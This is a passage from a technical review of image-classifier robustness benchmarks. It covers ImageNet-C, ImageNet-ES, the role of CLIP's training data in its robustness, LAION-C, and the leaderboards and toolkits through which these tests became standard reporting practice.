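From the overall correlation they concluded that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to collect damaged pictures. This conclusion is too strong, because they compared raw scores, so some of the correlation may only reflect that better models do better everywhere, and because simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did, which counts against the idea that each simulation works by imitating the condition it is named after. The low figure for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the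 same strong overall correlation, but it describes the same comparison in nearly the same words, so it is not independent confirmation.

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a real camera to produce corrupted images for image classification. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each with the lamps on and off, using many combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

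Their experiments on augmentation gave conflicting results. In one, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with basic colour changes. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In another, a published ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods scored 61.4% on the manually exposed photographs, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary network, although both networks were almost equally accurate on the original pictures.

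The fine-tuning experiment is probably the weaker evidence, because it used only the 1,000 ImageNet pictures from which the validation photographs were made, and these methods were designed for training on more than a million. But Baek and colleagues list ImageNet-21K pretraining for the published network in the other comparison, and if that is correct, the 11-point gain cannot be credited to augmentation alone.

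Adding real camera photographs to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-C, so learning to handle real exposure problems did little for simulated corruptions. The camera settings also mattered more than most changes to the network. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting, though the researchers could identify that setting only after seeing the results.

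Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographs of a glowing screen are an imperfect substitute for photographs of objects. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, with 192,000 test photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Prints reflect light as most objects do, but they are flat, like screens.

### Inferences from an ImageNet-C score

The evidence best supports using ImageNet-C to compare classifiers for conditions that closely match one of its corruptions. A classifier that does clearly better on simulated blur will probably do better on real blur, though by a smaller margin. The result for snow is also encouraging, but it comes from a segmentation study that did not control for ordinary accuracy. Developers need real pictures for fog or night driving. Scores on individual corruptions are more useful than the mCE for choosing a classifier,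 because robustness to one corruption can be almost unrelated to robustness to another.

Comparisons between different training methods need more care. If augmentation lowered one model's mCE and extra data or a larger network lowered another's, equal scores do not imply equal performance on real corruptions. Testing the augmented model on ImageNet-C̄ would help show how much of its gain is specific to the original corruptions.

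A low mCE does not justify expecting robustness to new locations, viewpoints or ways of collecting pictures, and it does not show how often a model will fail on real photographs. On Real Blurry Images, even the ResNet-50 with the lowest mCE misclassified more than half of the photographs.

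## Training data and test overlap: what CLIP's robustness scores show

OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and far outscored it on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and similar sets, although OpenAI had not trained it on ImageNet's labels. Researchers have since argued about why. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the web, where drawings, toys and blurred photographs are common. Its high score on ImageNet-R may therefore show only that its training data included many renditions.

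### How CLIP learns from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) wanted to build an image classifier that was not tied to a fixed list of classes. They collected images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They built the query list starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

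CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. In each training step the networks receive *N* pairs and have to match every image with its own text. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image *i* and text *j*, which is highest when their embeddings point in the same direction. Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

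The first fraction is close to 1 when image *i* is much more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is close to 1 when text *i* is much more similar to its own image than to the other images. The model also learns τ, which sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fractions. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's text from 32,767 wrong ones. An earlier version that wrote the caption word by word learned to recognise ImageNet classes roughly 12 times more slowly.

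To classify a picture, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog". CLIP embeds the sentences and picks the one most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the benchmark. Full sentences work better than bare class names, partly because most captions are sentences and single words can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for instance, has two "crane" classes, one for the machine and one for the bird. Averaging over 80 different sentence templates raised ImageNet accuracy by another 3.5 points.

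The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training images. Calling this result "zero-shot" slightly overstates it, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge, because they repeatedly checked results on full validation sets while developing the model.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

Radford and colleagues compared this model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

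| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The ImageNet-A row exaggerates CLIP's advantage because the filter used to select that set's images probably also penalises ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. CLIP's lead is still very large on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which had no such filter.

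The main claim was that CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. That figure is the best case, averaged over these five shifted sets and two sets of video frames. On ImageNetV2 alone, the drop in accuracy from ImageNet shrank from about 12 points to 6.

Radford and colleagues then fitted CLIP to ImageNet by training a new final layer on ImageNet's labelled images, leaving the image network unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Among those sets, accuracy rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet. It fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

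After fitting, CLIP lost almost all of its advantage in effective robustness, which compares a model with others of the same ImageNet accuracy. It still recognised nearly as many sketches and renditions as before. Its advantage shrank mainly because its ImageNet accuracy had risen, so it was now compared with more accurate models.

Radford and colleagues thought that a zero-shot model might be robust because it cannot exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet, but they added that the large, varied training set or the use of language could be responsible instead. Later results favour those other explanations. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned whole CLIP networks on ImageNet and found that most were still significantly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet, though their advantage shrank. Some of CLIP's robustness therefore comes from its original training and survives fine-tuning on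 ImageNet.

### Captions or pictures

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the sentences used in testing, and the matching objective. They ruled out the number of images based on the earlier experiments with smaller training sets.

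To test the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and ordinary labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and an old ImageNet release listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. The recovered text contained the class name for 94% of the images.

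They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images both as an ordinary classifier and with CLIP's method and the captions. Both kinds of model followed the same trend under distribution shift, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network made the models more accurate but added no effective robustness.

The models in this experiment were weak, and the version with full captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R. Flickr captions are also poor descriptions. One photograph of a payphone was captioned "I might have a thing with telephones". When Fang and colleagues replaced the captions with a plain template containing the class name, ImageNet accuracy rose to 50.5%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary web captions do not make a model robust when the pictures stay the same, but weaker evidence about captions that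 describe a picture in detail. A 2024 study by Xue and colleagues suggests that rich captions do contribute to robustness. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on caption quality.

A second experiment used a varied set of pictures but removed most of the language from training. YFCC-15M has about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, and CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the pictures alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify pictures, using labels they found by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, which worked for only 11% of the pictures. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's,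 although it used no language model.

The remaining two possible causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Changing the test sentences sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with other matching objectives had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kind of images it trained on. Crabbé and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger pool of models. CLIP models trained on six different collections from the web were robust, and those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not. They also found that the ImageNet-Captions models, like the robust ones, represented many distinct human concepts, so captions seem to enrich what a network learns without making it robust.

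Language still mattered in practice because it let OpenAI use hundreds of millions of varied pictures without paying anyone to label them. But "the kind of images" is a vague explanation for CLIP's robustness. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on drawings, or the training set might contain drawings.

### Out of distribution for which model?

Researchers call a test set "out of distribution" when its images differ in kind from the training images, so whether the term applies depends on what a model was trained on. ImageNet-R is out of distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but not necessarily for one trained on images from across the web.

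Hendrycks and colleagues faced the problem of overlap in 2020, when they introduced ImageNet-R. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on Instagram pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, by far the largest improvement in their study. Because Instagram has many renditions, they could not tell whether renditions were still a distribution shift for this network.

A training set can overlap with a test by containing the test pictures themselves or other pictures of the same kind. Radford and colleagues checked only for copies. Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of test images had a duplicate in CLIP's training data, and these duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had none because its pictures were newer than the training data. The duplicate detector probably missed some copies, but copying is not a plausible explanation for CLIP's 51-point lead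 on ImageNet-R. It is much harder to rule out that the lead came from training on other pictures of the same kind.

### Removing the closest matches

Because CLIP's training images are private, later researchers used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Models trained on it perform similarly to the original CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing their CLIP embeddings. A LAION-trained CLIP did much better on test images that resembled its training images, recognising 69% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures that had a near-duplicate in its training data but only 35% of those with no close match. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training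 set.

The researchers then made LAION no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is. For each test picture *t*, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION picture *x* that was closer:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

They applied this rule to a deduplicated version of LAION, containing about 200 million pictures, combined with ImageNet's training set. They then trained a new CLIP model on each reduced collection.

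| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing all the close matches from the training data lowered accuracy only slightly, to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would get about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's performance and that CLIP had learned more general features from a large and varied training set.

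They also identified the gap in this argument. The rule deleted a training sketch of a dog if it looked too much like a dog sketch in the test set, but it left many sketches of other things, and the model might have learned from those what sketches look like.

### Removing every rendition

A year later, the same group addressed this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) by trying to remove all renditions, whatever they depicted. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures with fine surface texture, as in photographs, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. The group then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the selected pictures were correct.

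By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures, or about 16 million, were renditions. So were at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures, although its annotators had been told to exclude them. The collection from the 2023 experiment still had more than 11 million renditions after close matches to all six tests were removed.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the strict classifier to build LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million pictures with almost no renditions. They trained CLIP models on it and on three other sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Several of these test sets contained pictures of the wrong kind, which the researchers removed before testing.

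| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Same, with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Same, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs improved slightly. The second and third rows are important controls because the strict filter had discarded most of LAION, including many ambiguous pictures, so LAION-Natural might have been too narrow in some other way. Putting renditions back restored the lost accuracy, so their absence is by far the most likely cause of the drop.

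The findings of the two studies are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen plenty of sketches, but none of them has to closely resemble the one in the test. The 2024 paper calls the apparent ability of web-trained models to handle unfamiliar styles an "illusion", and describes itself as a direct challenge to the same researchers' earlier conclusion.

"Illusion" is a little strong, because photographs did teach the models something about renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The experiments used a fairly small network and at most 57 million pictures. The loss was about the same at every training-set size from 4 million pictures up, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap, though nobody has run the experiment with billions.

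On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION. In the 2023 study, deleting close matches to those three tests from the training data had also barely changed the scores. Overlap in style explains most of CLIP's success on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but its success on unusual photographs must have another cause, perhaps the greater variety of photographs in its training data.

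### LAION-C: damage that is rare on the web

ImageNet-C has the same problem as ImageNet-R. Noise, blur, snow and JPEG damage are all common online, and nobody can ask a developer to keep them out of a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, responded with six distortions so artificial that even a web collection should contain few examples:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
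- Glitched shifts segments of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes neighbouring squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair, with 273 pictures per class. That makes about 131,000 distorted images.

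Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's images are further from web data than ImageNet-C's. They easily found LAION pictures that looked like ImageNet-C's corruptions. LAION-C is also about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image sets, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Finally, models scored lower on LAION-C, but this is the weakest evidence because the researchers chose distortions that models found hard and set the top strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer did no better than chance.

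They also had to show that the distorted pictures were still recognisable. So they further trained a large vision transformer, which had been pretrained on two billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned on ImageNet, on 336,000 distorted pictures.

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
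| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The large gains show that the network had not been using information that was available to it. They also show how much prior exposure to a distortion can raise a score, which is why tests should avoid distortions the network has already encountered.

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, a student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students earned a cash bonus for good scores. Across 11,400 trials, the best person and the best of 58 models did about equally well on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. The best model did much better than the best person on the other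 three distortions.

The ImageNet-C paper called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" in 2018, so this result is a reversal. Li and colleagues take it as evidence that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, not just familiar damage. But the comparison is narrower than the phrase "superhuman vision" suggests. It covers 16 easy classes and a short viewing time, and sets the best model for each distortion against the best of 19 people. Models and people also made different mistakes. The agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues suspect that models use cues that people ignore, including background pixels.

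The best models may also have been trained on such distortions, since data augmentation can introduce distortions that are rare on the web. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one picture into another, much as Stickers does. If the leading models were trained with something similar, their scores on Stickers would overstate their robustness to unfamiliar distortions, just as AugMix's resemblance to motion blur inflated scores on ImageNet-C.

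Even with that reservation, the LAION-C results are more encouraging than the LAION-Natural results. The two are compatible because a photograph behind a checkerboard pattern is still a photograph, while a cartoon may have none of the textures or proportions of the real object. Large models may handle new kinds of damage to familiar pictures well and still need examples of a new style.

### Coverage and generalisation

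A model can be robust to a condition because its training data covered that condition, or because it generalises to conditions absent from that data. ImageNet-R was designed to measure how well models trained on photographs generalise, but for a model trained on web data, it mostly measures how well its training data covered the test conditions.

Radford and colleagues found almost no images in CLIP's training data that resembled MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits. CLIP read only 88% of those digits correctly, fewer than a simple statistical classifier working directly on the pixels. CLIP was good at reading printed text on a screen, which is common online. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and instead relies on a training set so large that almost everything will be familiar.

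One reply is that a deployed model needs training data that covers the conditions it will face. Someone who wants to sort a museum's drawings has no reason to care whether the model learned to recognize them from other drawings or from photographs. Engineers usually know many of the conditions in advance, and collecting examples of fog may be easier than designing a network that handles fog without them. The LAION-Natural results also support this reply, since replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

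The reply works for conditions that developers can foresee and find pictures of, but it is weaker for rare events and for subjects that people seldom post online. CLIP did poorly at recognising German traffic signs and detecting tumours in tissue images, and its estimates of the distance to the nearest car could be close to random guessing. Robustness researchers most often mention driving and medicine when they connect their work with safety, and a web collection covers both badly.

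Coverage is also difficult for outsiders to check. The studies of LAION were possible only because anyone could search, sort and prune the training images. If the collection is private, a customer who sees a score of 88.9% on ImageNet-R cannot tell how many renditions the model trained on, and so has little basis for predicting how it will handle kinds of picture missing from the collection.

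## How the tests became routine: leaderboards, testbeds and company papers

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in the abstract of their 2019 paper that ImageNet-C "standardizes and expands the corruption robustness topic". It could become a standard only if other people ran the test the same way and readers came to expect papers to report the result.

Four signs that a test has become a reporting standard are fairly easy to check: a fixed procedure, shared code for running it, use by people outside the original group, and a regular row in results tables. By these signs, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R all became standards, although ImageNet-C appears less regularly in results tables than the other two. ImageNet-P and ImageNet-O spread much less.

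### The leaderboard for ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C's creators kept a leaderboard on the project's page, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy. The leaderboard is limited to ResNet-50s with 224×224 inputs, so a team cannot reach the top just by using a larger network. The creators also prefer that researchers test on the saved JPEG files instead of recreating the corruptions with their own code. The saved files have slight compression damage on top of each corruption, so testing on freshly corrupted images is slightly different.

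These are some of the entries that Ecosyste.ms preserves. Lower is better in both number columns.

| Method | Standalone | mCE | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment with AugMix | No | 53.6 | 24.2% |
| Assemble-ResNet50 | No | 56.5 | 17.9% |
| ANT (learned noise) | Yes | 63 | 23.9% |
| BlurAfterConv | Yes | 64.9 | 21.2% |

The clean error is useful because the mCE depends on general accuracy as well as resistance to corruption. Assemble-ResNet50 makes about a quarter fewer mistakes on clean images than the first-place network, but its mCE is almost three points worse. General accuracy therefore accounts for more of its good mCE than of the first-place network's.

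Even with fixed rules, a model's rank could depend on the source of its score. Schneider and colleagues, in their work on adapting to corruptions, reported an mCE of 52.3 for Assemble Net before adaptation. That was 4.2 points better than the leaderboard figure for Assemble-ResNet50 and would have put it first. The two tests may have used different versions of the network or different image sizes, but a reader who takes one number from each source could get the order wrong.

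ImageNet-P also had a short leaderboard. AugMix cut ResNet-50's flip rate on ImageNet-P from 58.0 with ordinary training to 37.4. ImageNet-P has a second score, based on how much the top five predictions change, but that column is blank for AugMix even though Hendrycks was one of the method's creators.

The amount of computation ImageNet-P requires may have discouraged people from using it. A full run takes over 15 million predictions, about four times as many as ImageNet-C, because each of 50,000 images has ten perturbations with more than 30 frames each. The drawback of ImageNet-O is that it cannot fairly test the many strong networks that trained on the larger ImageNet collection.

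### Shared code and stored predictions

When Taori and colleagues published their comparison of 204 models, they also released the code and results as the *ImageNet testbed*. Anyone can add a network by writing a short file with instructions to load it, resize and crop its images, and scale their pixel values. A second kind of file defines a test: it specifies a set of images and, optionally, a corruption, an adversarial attack or a list of classes to which the network must restrict its answers.

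Researchers can run any model in the testbed on any test without writing new evaluation code for each pair. The testbed also stores the models' individual predictions, so researchers can calculate a newly proposed score for old models without running them again.

The testbed can corrupt images after resizing and cropping them for a particular network, whereas the ImageNet-C leaderboard uses saved images already corrupted at 224×224 pixels. The difference matters for networks with larger inputs, because enlarging a blurred picture also enlarges the blur.

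Sharing code also spreads its errors to everyone who uses it. In July 2021 the testbed's maintainers corrected an error that had made ordinary accuracy on ObjectNet's classes about one point too low. In August they fixed another that had produced erratic results for some models on YTBB-Robust, one of the two sets of video frames.

The ObjectNet error probably did little harm to comparisons within the testbed, because it lowered the figures for all the models and moved the baseline with them. It could mislead someone who measured a new model correctly and compared it with the old baseline. The baseline score for ObjectNet would be too high, so the new model would look slightly less robust than it was. Errors of this size can matter, because many of the models in the study differ by about one point on ImageNetV2.

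The testbed's maintainers corrected the stored results for everyone, which would have been impossible if each group had kept its own code. They also added linear models, random forests and weak neural networks for *Accuracy on the Line*, a later study of how accuracy on ordinary data relates to accuracy on shifted data. But when Ecosyste.ms checked its listing in November 2024, nobody had changed the code since August 2023.

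Google Research built its own library, *Robustness Metrics* (Djolonga, Hubis, Minderer and colleagues, 2020). It loads ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, among other sets, and accepts any model that turns an input into a list of class scores. Users can request one measurement or a report that combines several. The library includes ready-made files for BiT and the Vision Transformer, two of Google's lines of image models.

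The library covers more than accuracy. It also measures whether predictions stay stable under natural changes and whether a model's confidence is justified. One of its examples computes the expected calibration error on ImageNet-A. In the usual form of this measure, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

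Here $n_b$ is the number of images in group *b*, and *n* is the total. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images and gets 40% of them right, that group contributes a gap of 50 points, weighted by its size. Two networks with the same accuracy on ImageNet-A can differ greatly on this score, and users can better tell when to distrust the one with the lower score.

By default, the library crops each ImageNet picture to its central 224×224 pixels, which makes the same procedure easy to repeat. Users can replace this step with their own, which a model built for larger images may need.

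Google Research designed the example models in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* so that researchers can analyse their outputs with the library. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the library in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, in an entry that names ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. The catalogue is for people who want AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe", so the tests had reached an audience beyond computer vision.

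### From adversarial attacks to corruptions

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that began with worst-case robustness. An early version of its site, apparently from late 2020, ranks networks only by how they perform under adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. The founders wanted to sort out a literature of more than 2,000 papers in which many defences had turned out weaker than their inventors claimed.

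Every entry was tested against the same set of attacks, AutoAttack. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of clean pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The leading entry scored 91.10% on clean pictures and 65.87% under attack.

Standardising these scores required some compromise. The most convincing way to test a defence is to design an attack specifically for it, but this is slow and depends on the attacker's skill. RobustBench's founders instead used a fixed set of attacks and restricted the kinds of network they would accept, because some designs can defeat a standard attack without being robust. Corruption tests avoid this problem because their images do not depend on the network. Two groups that test the same network on the same ImageNet-C files, prepared in the same way, should get the same score. This probably helped the test spread.

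The early RobustBench site mentioned plans to go beyond small adversarial changes. RobustBench later added a leaderboard for common corruptions on ImageNet, and in May 2022 Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues extended it with ImageNet-3DCC. *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* introduced that set, which alters ImageNet's validation images according to the geometry of the scene, so the damage can vary with the distance of the objects, as it often does in real photographs.

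"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" reports that ImageNet-3DCC reveals weaknesses that the ImageNet-C corruptions miss. This fits the results on ImageNet-C̄, where several augmentation methods lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar corruptions. RobustBench hosts both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, so readers can check whether a good ImageNet-C score extends to other kinds of damage. ImageNet-3DCC is still synthetic, so it cannot fully replace a test on real photographs.

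### Scores for models that people download

A leaderboard mostly attracts people with a robustness method to promote. The timm library reaches a wider group because programmers use it to download trained image models for many purposes. According to Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, the library's maintainers publish results on ImageNet and on shifted test sets for all models with pretrained weights, so a developer can see how a model does on ImageNet-A even if its creators never tested it on that dataset.

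The library's *Validation and Benchmark Results* lists five additions to the ordinary validation set: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of corrected labels for the original pictures. For each, the maintainers give a model's accuracy, its rank and the difference from its score on the ordinary set. The list omits ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-O.

The maintainers do not explain why they left out ImageNet-C, but its size is a plausible reason. They have many hundreds of models to test, and testing each one on all 75 versions of the validation set takes 75 times as long as testing it on the original. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, by contrast, together have fewer images than the original.

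Companies also build toolkits that include training code. *EasyRobust* (2025), from Alibaba, combines ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2 with adversarial attacks. Its developers complain that packages such as RobustBench only help people compare results, so they added code for 27 training methods and released more than 20 trained models.

The table shows which of the tests each resource covers, according to the resource's own description. The code for some resources may include more tests.

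| Resource | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Main thing it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' leaderboard | Yes | – | – | Network and image size |
| ImageNet testbed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evaluation code and class lists |
| Robustness Metrics | Yes | Yes | Not named | Definitions of scores |
| RobustBench | Yes | – | – | Public ranking |
| timm results | – | Yes | Yes | Same tests for every listed model |
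| EasyRobust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training and testing in one package |

### Why the same score can mean different things

Class lists cause some of the largest misunderstandings. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and researchers usually ignore a network's outputs for the other 800. This makes the task easier, because the network cannot make an error by predicting one of the missing classes.

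ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes. That drop of 56 points is the fair measure, because the model's usual score of 76.1% covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and would make the drop look like 40 points. *Validation and Benchmark Results* also compares matching classes, giving separate ordinary scores for each set of 200.

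With stronger models, comparing accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on the whole of ImageNet can completely hide a drop in accuracy, because the model chooses from only 200 classes on ImageNet-R and from 1,000 on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 76.2% on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that it recognises cartoons and tattoos better than photographs.

Changing only the image size changed Noisy Student's mCE by 1.7 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence for a new method if the networks being compared took images of different sizes.

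The scores of CLIP-like models also depend on the sentences used to describe the classes, so a table that names only the model and the test omits a choice that can change the score by several points. When Feuer and colleagues ran a published CLIP model, some of their results differed from OpenAI's figures by as much as 6%. They describe these results as outliers and do not explain them, but a 6% difference is larger than many claimed improvements.

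Methods that adapt to the test images involve more choices. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 of these methods on CLIP and varied the settings of two, TPT and TPS. TPT adjusts the wording that represents each class, and TPS shifts the list of numbers that represents the class. Varying only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, changed TPT's accuracy by up to 5.3 points and TPS's by up to 7.1.

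The number of altered copies of each test picture mattered about as much. Using more copies added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, without further updates to the model. TPT gained about four points from taking 20 update steps instead of one, but the run took 15 times as long. If a group tunes its own method carefully and runs competitors with default settings, its results may only reflect the extra tuning. Huang and colleagues ran all the methods in shared code, which removes some of these differences, though the code can still suit one method better than another.

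### Which results companies chose to report

Google and OpenAI used different tests to support their early robustness claims. Google tested Noisy Student on synthetic corruptions and ImageNet-A, while OpenAI's main comparison for CLIP used only natural distribution shifts.

By 2022, Feuer and colleagues knew of no large private model whose developers had reported results on ImageNet-C. They tested the public models themselves but took the figures for private models from the companies' papers, so their comparison had gaps.

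Their table gives the share of ImageNet accuracy that each model keeps, averaged separately over natural and artificial shifts. These are some of the company models in it.

| Model | Company | ImageNet accuracy | Kept under natural shifts | Kept under artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | Google | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| SEER | Meta | 85.8% | 67.8% | No result |
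| BASIC | Google | 85.7% | 97.3% | No result |
| Vision Transformer, ViT-L/16 | Google | 85.2% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| ALIGN | Google | 76.4% | 98.2% | No result |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |

Like CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC were trained on captioned pictures, but on far more of them, with 1.8 billion for ALIGN and 6.6 billion for BASIC. SEER, a network with about ten billion parameters, was trained on a billion pictures without labels or captions. Meta's paper about it, by Priya Goyal and colleagues (2022), includes "more robust" in its title.

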